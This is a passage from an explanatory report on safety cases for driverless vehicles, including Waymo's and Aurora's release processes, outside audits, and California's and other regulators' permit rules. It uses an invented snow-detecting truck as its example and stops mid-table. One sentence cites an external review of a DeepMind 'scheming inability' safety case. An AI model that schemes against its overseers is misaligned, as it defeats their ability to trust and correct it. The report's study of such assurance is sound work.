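All four documents keep the claim and a route to its evidence, but the shorter ones leave out the doubts. A miss rate of 0.5 per cent in 400 runs is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.6 per cent, and the rate might be higher in natural snow. An executive who reads "99.5 per cent detection" has a correct figure but no reason to ask about either problem. The conformity case follows the order of the standard, so if no clause mentions ploughed snow on the hard shoulder, a certifier may never learn that G1.4 is open.

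Every derived statement should carry a reference to the goal it came from. If a writer in the press office drafts "the truck always pulls over safely", a colleague can follow the reference to G1.4, find no support for the claim, and delete the sentence. When engineers replace the snow sensor, they can use the references to find every document that relies on the old tests. The references also matter after a crash. Loba and colleagues expect courts to examine the argument in liability cases, and a company would struggle to defend a public statement that its engineers had never supported.

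However, a summary can refer to the correct goal and still be inaccurate. For example, "The truck detects heavy snow" refers to G1.1.2 but suggests that the truck always detects it. Somebody who knows the evidence has to compare the wording with the goal each time, and Loba and colleagues recognise that turning the argument into another document introduces uncertainty. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024), by some of the same group, describes a release process with documents for decision makers, but for demonstration vehicles. The 2026 conference version of the newer paper leaves a worked example of the derivation to a later article, so the proposal is still mostly an outline.

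### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has described its release decisions in unusual detail. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) presents the structure of its safety case, and the *Journal of Safety Research* published a later version in 2026. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how ISO 26262 defines safety. Under this claim, Waymo sorts hazards by whether they arise in the vehicle, including its sensors and computers, in the way the software drives, or in running the service, including remote staff and maintenance.

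This structure did not specify how executives get from the argument to a decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with twelve criteria that Waymo assesses before it approves a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo's staff assess |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether they have found the causes of hazards and reduced each one that exceeds the risk target |
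| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software handles conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
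| Impeded progress | How often and how long vehicles stop improperly, get stranded or hold up traffic |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the software obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How the software behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug, and whether staff have dealt with it |
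| Risk management | Whether each risk that remains above "very low" has an approved resolution on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and, if necessary, suspend it |

Hazard analysis is a direct input to the first criterion. Analysts look for malfunctions, functions that are inadequate even when they work as designed, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. For each cause, they estimate the likelihood and the worst plausible harm before any safety measures are in place. The likelihood estimate, which STPA leaves out, helps Waymo decide which causes need further measures.

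The high-severity criterion addresses the worry that the list of hazards is incomplete. Staff track how often they discover new situations with a high potential for injury. A falling rate suggests that few remain undiscovered, unless conditions have been easier, as in a winter without snow.

The release decision then involves three levels of staff. A specialist owns each evaluation method and reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The safety board makes the decision and is accountable for it. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target once the results are in.

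The board can set conditions when it approves a release. It can leave out part of the ODD, such as denser fog, and it can phase the rollout, cap the fleet's mileage, and divide the mileage among cities. Favarò and colleagues treat these choices as ways of controlling residual risk.

A mileage cap can reduce the chance of a serious crash early in a release. Suppose the truck's executives accept a risk of one serious crash per 50 million kilometres. A fleet of 100 trucks that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one serious crash in its first year. Capping the whole fleet at 2 million kilometres that year lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. The cap doesn't make individual trips safer, and it slows down learning about unlisted hazards. If the fleet meets none in those 2 million kilometres, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that they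 arise less than about 1.5 times per million kilometres.

The board weighs the criteria by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different kinds of risk into one number. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past. When a risk stays above "very low" after mitigation, it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline and needs review and approval, which leaves a record of any disagreement about that risk. There is less of a procedure for disagreement about the release as a whole. Senior leaders can question any of the technical experts, but the paper describes no way for a method owner to challenge the committee's recommendation.

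An outsider can't repeat the board's judgement either, because the paper omits the targets and refers readers to other Waymo papers for some of them. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. This is a fair point about common benchmarks, but it does not explain why Waymo could not list its own targets.

The board judges a release against the criteria, and the safety case supports this process. Waymo uses it to explain why the criteria are reasonable and to check that staff apply them as described. Safety specialists who did not develop the methods write the case, the method owners check it for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them work at Waymo, so they may overlook the same problems as their colleagues.

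Waymo also wrote a summary for the public, *Safe to Deploy* (2025), which offers the company's approach to the industry as "a concrete, proven model". The paper describes the criteria as "not intended to be sufficient" for establishing the absence of unreasonable risk, and adds that other companies need many further processes to use them. The summary mentions neither this caveat nor the omission of the targets. It links to the paper, but few members of the public are likely to follow the link.

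### Aurora and the Open Autonomy framework

Aurora ties its safety case more closely to the launch decision, since it won't launch until the case is closed. Its framework came from Uber's self-driving unit, which Aurora acquired in 2021. Wagner and Carlan credit that unit with the first safety case for self-driving cars.

Anyone can browse the top four levels of Aurora's argument online, drawn in GSN. They start from five claims:

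- The vehicle drives proficiently in normal operation.
- It is fail-safe.
- Aurora continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes.
- The vehicle is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company is trustworthy.

The first chapters of Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) follow the same order, from proficiency to resilience. The report comes close to the public safety report that Loba and colleagues have in mind, because a reader can go from a chapter to the claim behind it. However, the online argument gives claims without test results, so a reader could notice a missing claim but could not tell whether the published ones are true.

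In May 2025, after Aurora had closed its safety case and its driverless trucks were carrying freight in Texas, the company added a human observer because of concerns about the hardware. *Aurora Advances Autonomous Trucking Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes this as a precaution and reports no harm. The decision may have had nothing to do with the strength of Aurora's evidence, but closing the case evidently had not resolved everyone's doubts or settled how the trucks would run.

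The Open Autonomy framework is a template that any developer can adapt. Its top claim is that the automated driver is "safe enough to operate" in its ODD, and Wagner and Carlan support this with three groups of claims. "Live It Right" covers the company's safety culture and management. "Engineer It Right" covers hazard analysis, design and testing. "Operate It Right" covers dangers that appear in service and the limits the company sets on operations, such as routes that avoid school zones. Aurora's claim about a trustworthy company belongs in the first group, its claim about continuous improvement in the third, and its other three claims in the second.

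The framework has to deal with the fact that, before launch, no developer has driven enough without a human at the wheel to show statistically that its vehicles crash less often than people do. Wagner and Carlan would let a company launch on a well-founded expectation of low risk if it combines testing, rigorous engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture, an approach they call "positive trust balance". This is reasonable, but it relies partly on culture, which is the hardest part for an outsider to check. As a safeguard, they would not let a company justify low standards for the first release by saying that later updates will fix the bugs.

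Under "Engineer It Right", the company draws a fault tree for each hazard and estimates how often each cause will occur. For the truck, the tree for driving too fast in snow would include an estimate of how often sensors get caked. The company would later check that estimate against the fleet's records, and a mismatch would be an early warning that its argument is wrong. The approach works better for caked sensors than for software errors, where Leveson and Thomas's objection to fault trees applies.

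Wagner and Carlan published nine levels of the argument because they believe safety should not be a competitive advantage. They did not publish their templates for the evidence. A developer can copy the claims for free, but has to work out how much evidence is enough or pay someone else to do so.

### What have outsiders checked?

So far, most information about the companies' procedures comes from the companies themselves. Several of them hired outside auditors in 2025 and 2026, but the audits vary widely in what they cover.

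In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced an audit of its safety case programme by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. The auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims, finding evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies. Waymo reports that the programme met the best practice of the Autonomous Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. This is evidence that Waymo has an orderly process for building its case. The announcement includes no judgment on whether particular claims are true or whether the vehicles are safe enough.

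Edge Case, formerly Edge Case Research, looked further into the content of Aurora's case. In June 2026, it reported that it had spent three months on the audit, reviewing the structure of the whole case and checking a sample of claims that it chose itself. It found that the case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained, and that the sampled claims were well supported.

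An auditor who checks only a sample of claims can miss poorly supported ones, and the risk depends on how the auditor chooses the sample. If ten of a case's 1,000 claims lack proper support, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten. An experienced auditor would do better by picking the claims that matter most or look weakest, but the announcement gives neither the number of claims nor the method of selection. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* describes the sample as "representative", but that word does not appear in Edge Case's announcement.

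The auditor, Edge Case, also has ties to Aurora. Aurora hired it, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on its board. Edge Case discloses this and says that Urmson neither selects projects nor influences reports. Edge Case had earlier reviewed Uber's framework before Uber published it, and Aurora's case derives from that framework. An auditor that has already approved an argument's structure may be slow to see what that structure leaves out. Torc has a similar arrangement. It is aligning its case with the Open Autonomy framework, which Edge Case wrote, and Edge Case assesses the result.

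News of an audit can also sound stronger than the audit itself. In April 2025 the driverless-truck company Gatik (2025) replaced a press release with a corrected one, whose headline says that its safety case and functional safety approaches "underwent independent assessment" from TÜV SÜD, without giving a result. Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD* called the assessment a validation, which implies to customers that the trucks passed. Demaitre (2025), in *Gatik gets independent safety assessment from TUV SUD for autonomous logistics*, also used "validation" for the same event, along with "review" and "assessment", which do not imply a pass.

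Customers are an important audience for these announcements. In FreightWaves' *Third-party validation*, Gatik's head of safety innovation said that outside data helps start conversations with companies unsure about the technology, and Gatik promised to publish what TÜV SÜD and Edge Case found. In 2022, the Canadian grocer Loblaw had outside experts assess Gatik's system for three months. A customer that commissions its own review has more reason to look for faults than a developer that wants to sell its system.

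A favourable audit covers only the questions the auditor asked. Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its programme for working with emergency services and found that it followed industry best practice. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The letter went to developers in general and is not a finding against Waymo, but it suggests that industry best practice may not be demanding enough.

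TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance raises a similar question. The auditors spent several days observing the staff who answer the cars' requests for help, and again found the programme in line with industry practice. About a month after Waymo announced the result, a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic signals in San Francisco. In total, 829 Waymo vehicles worked in the affected area at some point during the outage. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo told California's regulator that the circumstances were a "novel challenge" for its fleet. A review of training and policies is unlikely to settle whether remote staff can cope when a whole district loses its signals, so that needs a stress test.

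An auditor should also ask what the company used the safety case for. Outside reviewers of a safety case for one of Google DeepMind's general-purpose AI models could not determine whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

### Two meanings of "safe"

When the truck's engineers call it safe, they mean that it poses no unreasonable risk, but many people will think they mean it poses no risk. Loba and colleagues call these the relative and absolute meanings of "safe". A company that uses the relative meaning can mislead the public without saying anything false if its audience assumes the absolute one.

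The engineers have good reasons for using "safe" in a relative sense. ISO Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms, recognises that every product carries some risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) applies this to automated vehicles, stating that even one that behaves exactly as specified carries residual risk because it shares open traffic with others. If "safe" meant free of risk, no vehicle could be called safe, with or without a driver.

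The difference becomes obvious as a fleet grows. At one serious crash per 50 million kilometres, the 100 trucks have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one within five years. A fleet of 1,000 trucks would average two a year. Those crashes would be consistent with the engineers' claim, since they accepted that rate from the start. But a resident who understood "safe" as "won't crash" would see the first crash as proof that the company had lied.

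Good average safety figures may do little to change that reaction. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo had been presenting statistics to show that its cars are safer than human drivers, but published more about how its software works after incidents in which pets died. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo want release decisions to consider both averages and single events, because a low crash rate does not excuse unacceptable behaviour in a particular situation.

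Companies often qualify the word "safe", as in Aurora's *Guiding the industry*, which describes its trucks as "acceptably safe". This is more accurate, but it doesn't tell the reader how much risk Aurora accepts, and a headline writer can easily drop the adverb. A better sentence in the truck's safety report would give a crash rate, the conditions and a comparison. For example, the company could write that it expects about one serious crash per 50 million kilometres on this motorway outside heavy snow, and add the figure for trucks with human drivers on the same road.

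A clear risk figure doesn't settle who decides whether the risk is reasonable. Wagner and Carlan say that what counts as reasonable depends on the organisation's appetite for risk, while Loba and colleagues equate a reasonable level with one that society accepts. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) reports that international and EU rules both take human driving as the baseline. The truck company's executives can decide how much risk their company will take, but they can't decide on their own how much other people on the motorway should accept.

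## What do regulators ask for, and what do they decide with it?

A company's executives cannot decide alone how much risk other road users should bear, so governments make part of that decision. Some now require the company's safety argument before they license a driverless vehicle, and California's rules are unusually detailed. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They make a safety case part of the application for a permit, and they end the state's ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The company behind the invented truck could therefore apply to run it there. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements do not change, according to the legal blog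 Inside Global Tech.

### California's definition and its fourteen elements

Section 227.02(xx) of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as the manufacturer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that its safety engineering keeps the system from creating an unreasonable risk of crashes, deaths or injuries, or of making an injury worse. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The definition doesn't prescribe a notation, so a company may use GSN diagrams or plain prose.

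An applicant describes its evidence in five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns malfunctions;
- safety of the intended function, which concerns functions that work as designed but are still inadequate;
- artificial intelligence safety;
- cybersecurity;
- operational safety.

The description must also cover fourteen "core safety information elements". If one does not apply, the company has to justify leaving it out. Four of them, marked with an asterisk below, apply only to driverless testing and deployment.

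| Element | What the company describes |
|---|---|
| 1. Use case | How the vehicles will operate among the public |
| 2. Operational design domain* | The conditions the system is designed for |
| 3. System design | How the main parts interact, leaving out proprietary details |
| 4. Vehicle integration | Changes to the base vehicle and their effect on its safety features |
| 5. Validation and verification | How the company tests, finishes its tests and deals with failed ones |
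| 6. Human-machine interaction | How the vehicle communicates with people where safety depends on it |
| 7. Safety management system | Policy, promotion, risk management and assurance, with examples of incidents the system dealt with |
| 8. Fleet operations and maintenance | How staff track damage, inspections and return to service |
| 9. Remote operations* | When staff help, what they can see, the average and longest delays on the link, and staff training |
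| 10. Incident response | Plans, drills and investigations of root causes |
| 11. After a crash | Support for the people involved, and data collection |
| 12. First responders* | How the vehicles interact with emergency services |
| 13. Cybersecurity | The method for managing security threats |
| 14. Misuse* | Guidance for passengers, and the system's response to misuse |

Hazard analysis results play a surprisingly small part in this list. Under the first element, the description "may include" a list of likely hazards, along with the expected fleet size and other details. No element requires a hazard log, a fault tree or an STPA table. Evidence of functional safety would normally be based on such analyses, but a company could describe the evidence without showing the analyses. The fifth element comes closer to the problem of the incomplete hazard list, because the company may explain how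 its tests cover "unknown unsafe" scenarios, but this explanation is also optional.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which governs commercial use after testing, is more specific about the truck's weakness. The applicant must identify the conditions its vehicles cannot handle, and the regulation gives snow, fog and black ice as examples. The applicant must also describe how it identifies weather that calls for a stop, and what the vehicle does outside its ODD. These requirements correspond closely to the claims that the truck's software determines snowfall correctly (G1.1.2), recognises that the truck is leaving its ODD (G1.2) and starts the manoeuvre (G1.3).

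The claim that the truck ends up in a safe place (G1.4) could pass review without support. The regulation lists moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes as one acceptable reaction, so the company could complete the form by truthfully writing that its truck is designed to stop on the hard shoulder. Only a reviewer who thought to ask about ploughed snow would notice the problem.

In comments on the draft rules, LiveRoad Analytics asked the state to require weather forecasting and real-time monitoring of conditions in every system. The DMV declined to prescribe particular sensors or analytics. Manufacturers must instead show, through the safety case and their operational reports, that their vehicles can cope with the weather in their ODD. The truck's designers can therefore choose between a second sensor and a better forecast, but the state has no minimum standard for detecting snow and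 depends on reviewers to notice a poor solution.

### Why a description, and why not a "completed" one?

The company submits a "comprehensive description" of its safety case rather than the whole case. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, in which the agency justifies the rules and answers comments, explains that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous", so the description should set out how the evidence supports the case. The company keeps the evidence itself, but the DMV can ask for more information whenever it thinks this is necessary to assess safety.

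This is a reasonable way to keep an application readable, but the reviewer then depends on the company's summary. The truck company could accurately write that 400 tests support its claim about snowfall, and a reviewer would have to ask for the test report to learn that the software missed the snow in two of them.

An earlier draft of the rules required a "completed" safety case. The California DMV removed the word after comments from stakeholders, because manufacturers have to refine a safety case throughout the system's life. While preparing the final statement, officials found the word still in the definition and deleted it there too. The change fits engineering practice, since new data from the road can always reopen a claim. But it also removed an easy reason for the DMV to reject an argument with open goals. Without the word, the truck's company could apply while G1.4 is still undeveloped,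 and officials would have to decide whether the gap is serious enough to block the permit.

The agency also removed a requirement of "compliance with" the five areas. It recognises that no single standard covers every aspect of an automated driving system's safety, so a company must address each area "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices" and say which ones it used. The fourteen elements reflect the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group whose guidance TÜV SÜD also used to audit Waymo's safety case programme. A favourable audit and a complete application are therefore less independent of each other than they look, since the auditor and the state may both omit anything missing from the consortium's list.

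### What the DMV can decide

A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply for deployment. Each stage requires a minimum mileage, which is 50,000 miles for most cars. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without, part of which may come from other states if the conditions are comparable. Applicants for deployment also submit a year of data on collisions, hard braking and, depending on the level of automation, either system failures or vehicles that got stuck in traffic lanes.

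The California DMV must approve a deployment application if the company has submitted everything required and its testing satisfies officials that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The amended text shows that officials previously had to be satisfied that the vehicles "are safe to operate on public roads". The state has thus replaced a word that many people understand as "free of risk" with the engineers' relative meaning of safety. But companies must still certify that they are satisfied their vehicles "are safe for deployment on public roads in California". One application therefore contains both meanings, and a newspaper is more likely to quote the company's certificate.

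If the application falls short, the agency can refuse it, and the company can ask for a hearing. After approval, officials have a range of powers:

- They can restrict a permit by cutting the fleet, the hours or the ODD, or by requiring a test driver or support person in the vehicle.
- They can suspend or revoke a permit, normally with 30 days' notice.
- They can act immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard, or if the company misrepresented safety information or deployed functions it had not disclosed.

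The power to restrict a permit lets the DMV respond to a weakness in one claim. If the truck failed to detect heavy snow twice in its first winter, officials could ban it from the mountain section of its route between November and March. If they could only suspend the permit, they would have to choose between stopping every truck and doing nothing.

A company also has a legal reason to keep its statements accurate, because a responsible person must sign each plan or report in the deployment application under penalty of perjury. If the company writes in the description that the truck "always" detects heavy snow, the signer has sworn to a claim that the company's own test results contradict.

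### What companies and critics wanted

The California DMV received 80 written comments during the first comment period and heard 30 speakers at a public hearing. Several truck developers wanted the DMV to rely more on the safety case, mostly in place of other requirements. Aurora argued that the safety case, unlike road mileage, is a reliable sign that a system can operate safely in its ODD, and suggested using it to assess small extensions of the ODD. Kodiak called the mileage thresholds arbitrary and potentially wasteful. Aurora, Kodiak and Gatik all objected to a rule that keeps heavy automated trucks off most roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. Gatik preferred to use the safety case to judge whether a truck could handle a particular road.

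Daimler Truck wanted the state to rely on safety cases, federal crash reports and police notices of traffic violations instead of monthly reports on braking and disengagements (when a vehicle leaves autonomous mode). The DMV agreed that disengagements are a poor measure, since drivers often take over for routine reasons, and dropped those reports. It kept a narrower requirement to report hard braking.

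It also kept the mileage thresholds and the restriction on slow roads, although it relaxed the exceptions and no longer requires a list of every route. It kept the thresholds because test data allow officials to compare a vehicle's performance with the claims in the company's description. This is a good reason to require both a safety argument and test miles, since an argument can be persuasive but wrong, and road testing is one of the few ways to show that without relying on the company's interpretation.

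Knight-Swift, a haulage company, thought the state was asking too little. It considered 500,000 miles too few to compare automated trucks with human-driven ones, and it wanted to ban driverless testing with refrigerated food and flatbed loads, which need regular attention on the road. The DMV kept the figure, citing fleet testing in other states, and left such loads to existing rules on commercial vehicles.

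Two members of the public proposed a "strike system", in which a company with more than three accidents would face a public hearing and possibly a suspension. The DMV rejected this as too rigid and pointed to its power to act on any sign of unreasonable risk. A fixed count would be a poor measure because it doesn't account for fault, severity or miles driven. A company with 1,000 trucks would pass three accidents long before a company with ten, even if its trucks were safer. But under the proposal, residents could have worked out for themselves when the state had to act, an advantage the adopted rules lack.

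### When the company must update its case

A company with a deployment permit must file an amended application before it makes any of seven changes:

- operation at a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a rise of more than 15 mph in top speed;
- a new geographic area;
- removal of a restriction, such as the exclusion of snow;
- a new vehicle make or model;
- different days or hours of operation.

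The application describes the updated safety case and supports it with data from road tests or simulation. The company also needs more test miles, at least 250,000 for heavy trucks. The DMV has to approve the amendment before the company deploys the change.

All seven triggers concern what the vehicle is allowed to do, so a change to how it does the same job does not trigger an application. For example, if the truck's engineers replaced the snow sensor with a cheaper model, or retrained the software that interprets its readings, they would invalidate the test evidence for G1.1.2. The draft rules contained an eighth trigger, but the California DMV removed it because it might delay useful changes, such as a quick software update that helps emergency crews switch off the system.

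The draft also required a company to submit a modified safety case within ten business days of any material change to the core elements. Commenters said that it was unclear which changes were "material" and that the technical evidence would be a burden. The agency dropped the requirement and now receives a description with an application or when it sends the company a formal request for information.

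A testing permit lasts two years, and the company must describe its safety case again when it renews. But a deployment permit remains valid until the company surrenders it or the state suspends or revokes it. Unless the company makes one of the seven changes, or officials ask for an update, the DMV could still have only the original description of a commercial fleet after years of software updates. A scheduled resubmission, say every two years, would close this gap without requiring anybody to define a material change.

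### Europe, the United Nations and Great Britain

The European Union requires approval of a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 extends this to fully automated vehicles, including those that carry goods between hubs on a predefined route, as the truck does. The manufacturer submits documentation of its safety concept and shows that it has a working safety management system. A national type-approval authority assesses both, with tests on a track and on the road, and can refuse or withdraw approval. The manufacturer must report on the vehicles in service and return to the authority when it changes the approved type.

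The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, reportedly adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. It combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, tests, and monitoring after launch. Under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty that governs such regulations, countries have six months after formal notification to object, so the regulation cannot enter into force before the end of 2026. Once it does, countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals. The first authority's review will therefore matter more, because a weak assessment in one country would put vehicles on the roads of others.

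Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise a vehicle. The vehicle must pass a "self-driving test", which requires it to be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Officials judge this using a statement of safety principles, and the Act requires ministers to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case.

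The principles are still in draft, so a company cannot yet know how officials will apply the comparison with careful and competent drivers. Such drivers slow down in snow or stay at home, so the truck's team might have to show that it would stop driving as early as they would. The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold relevant facts, so a company's duty goes beyond answering the questions on a form.

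### The federal approach in the United States

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, does not approve models before sale. The standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection, and none includes a general test of how well software drives. An autonomous truck with ordinary controls could therefore enter the market without any federal official reading its safety case. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

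A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from some standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained one in July 2026. Federal law allows temporary exemptions on several grounds, including that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The agency must publish notice of the application and invite comments, and it can attach conditions. The statute does not require a safety case, though an applicant may include one to support its petition. The legal comparison starts from the missing equipment, while a safety case has to cover everything that could make the vehicle dangerous.

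A company with the exemption still needs state permission. For vehicles without manual controls, California DMV requires the description of the safety case and either compliance with the federal standards or evidence of an approved exemption. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a larger role for safety cases through AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case.

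| Authority | What the company submits | Who reviews it | What they can refuse or withdraw | What prompts an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A description of the safety case, test data and certificates | The DMV, with outside experts if it wishes | The permit, in whole or in part | Seven listed changes, or a request from officials |
| European Union | Documentation of the safety concept, and evidence of safety management | A national type-approval authority | Type-approval | A change to the approved type |
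| United Nations | A safety case, and evidence of safety management | A national approval authority | Approval under the regulation | A change to the approved type, or findings in service |
| Great Britain | Evidence that the vehicle passes the self-driving test | The Secretary of State for Transport | Authorisation | The company's duty to keep the vehicle up to the test |
| United States (federal) | Nothing before sale, or a petition for an exemption | NHTSA, for the petition | The exemption | Defects and crashes, which the company must report |

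### A truck in a mine

Different law applies off public roads. If the developer also sells its truck to an open-pit mine in the EU, where it hauls rock and never leaves the site, the truck counts as machinery and, from January 2027, falls under Machinery Regulation 2023/1230. The manufacturer must assess the risks and keep technical documentation that lists the applicable safety requirements, the protective measures for each, and any residual risk. This documentation is close to a hazard log, much closer than anything on California's list of elements.

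The safety argument has to follow the same requirements. Under the regulation, manufacturers of autonomous mobile machinery have two main ways to protect people from a moving vehicle. They can confine it to an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or equip it to detect people and obstacles. In this invented case, the top claim might be that the truck injures nobody in the haulage area, and the table shows how the supporting claims could correspond to legal requirements.

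| Claim in the mine truck's argument | Matching requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can enter the haulage area while trucks are driving | Enclosed zone with protection around it | Tests of the gates and of the signal that stops the trucks |
| The truck detects a person who has got inside | Detection of people and obstacles | Trials in dust, in darkness and with people lying down |
| A supervisor can stop the truck from the control room | Supervisory function for the autonomous mode | Timed stops, including with a weak radio signal |

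The fence makes the safety argument simpler than it would be on a motorway. The developer controls who enters, so the list of possible encounters is short, and the law would accept the fence without the detection system. But the fence moves much of the risk to the gate. When a mechanic goes in to repair a truck, the argument depends on the mine's procedure for confirming that the other trucks have stopped, which the mine operator is responsible for carrying out. The manufacturer can specify the procedure in its instructions but cannot make people follow it, so somebody has to gather evidence of how the mine's staff use the gate, in addition to any claim about its hardware.

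The reviewer differs too. For many kinds of machinery, the manufacturer assesses its own product and declares that it conforms. The regulation requires an outside body to assess certain products, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Whether an official reads the argument for the mine truck may therefore depend on how its person-detection system works. The authorities can demand the documentation for other products, but they often have no reason to until an accident.

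### Who can check the argument?

Secrecy limits who can find mistakes in a company's safety argument. The California DMV protects confidential business information under the state's exemptions for trade secrets, and outside experts sign confidentiality agreements. Without these protections, companies would have a reason to leave sensitive weaknesses out of the description. But a local fire chief or a rival engineer, who might recognise a missing hazard, cannot study the full argument. Local authorities receive notice of the ODD, the roads, the start date and the hours of operation, but not the company's reasons for believing the trucks are safe.

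A regulator could publish more without revealing design secrets. The truck company has little commercial reason to hide that its argument assumes a clear hard shoulder. If the DMV published the main claims and assumptions of each case, the motorway's snowplough crews could point out that this assumption is false.

Officials also need time and a wide range of skills. The five areas in California's rules call for specialists in electronics, machine learning, cybersecurity and fleet operations, and few agencies employ all of them. State law encourages the DMV to consult outside experts, and the new rules confirm that it "may" do so. The provision does not specify when the DMV should consult them, or how it should choose experts with no ties to the applicant. Finding such experts is difficult in a small field. Edge Case, for example, has ties to both Aurora and Torc.

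The timetable is also tight. Once a deployment application is complete, the California DMV has 30 business days, about six weeks, to notify the company of deficiencies in its content. Edge Case needed three months to audit Aurora's safety case, and it examined only a sample of the claims. The DMV's reviewers read a shorter document, but they also have to determine what it leaves out.

The hardest part is deciding when a risk is unreasonable. California sets no maximum crash rate, and none of its fourteen elements requires the company to state a risk target. The mileage thresholds are not an adequate substitute. Suppose the truck completes both test stages, a total of a million miles (1.6 million kilometres), without a serious crash. At 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that serious crashes happen less than about once per 540,000 kilometres. The company's executives had accepted one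 per 50 million kilometres, a rate more than 90 times lower. To demonstrate that rate by mileage alone, the trucks would have to drive about 150 million kilometres without a serious crash. Half a million of the required miles are also driven with a safety driver, who may have prevented some serious crashes.

The 2022 text of the EU regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for market introduction. At 80 km/h that is one death per 800 million kilometres, a distance the truck company's fleet of 100 vehicles would take 80 years to drive. Such a figure makes the company's claim clear and lets an official reject an argument for a higher death rate. Someone still has to judge the argument, because the evidence for such a rate has to come from simulation, component tests and assumptions about how they combine.

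Without a number, a reviewer can still test whether the argument is sound. She can ask what crash rate the company accepted and why, then choose one important claim and trace it to the evidence. For the truck, she might ask how far the visibility sensor can misread and discover that the 400-metre threshold lets the truck keep driving outside its ODD. This takes an afternoon and no statistical theory, but she needs the test report as well as the description. The rules let DMV officials decide whether to request that report.

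## Does a structured argument help people judge safety, or does it mislead them?

A DMV reviewer can use a structured argument to trace the truck's snowfall claim (G1.1.2) back to its test report. Supporters think this helps her judge the truck's safety better. Critics worry that the argument will reassure her instead, because the people who wrote it wanted the permit. Either could happen with a given safety case, and researchers have gathered little evidence on how often each does.

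### The case for writing the reasoning down

Without an explicit argument, a reviewer has to work out why the company thinks its test reports show that its truck is safe. In *Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) identifies scattered evidence and implicit arguments as obstacles to sound judgement. He also notes that developers know more about their products than regulators do, so a regulator who has to guess at the reasoning starts at a disadvantage.

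Ordinary prose can also hide the reasoning. According to *Safety Case Development*, the volume of low-level analysis for a large system can obscure the main argument, and a single linear document makes it hard to show how the parts relate. SCSC reports that reviewers often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument, and may then spend several rounds of comments on presentation before they get to the content.

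The logic behind GSN goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided everyday arguments into six parts in the 1950s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) treats these parts as the foundation of every safety argument notation. The table applies them to the truck's 400 test runs in artificial snow.

| Part | What it does | In the truck's argument |
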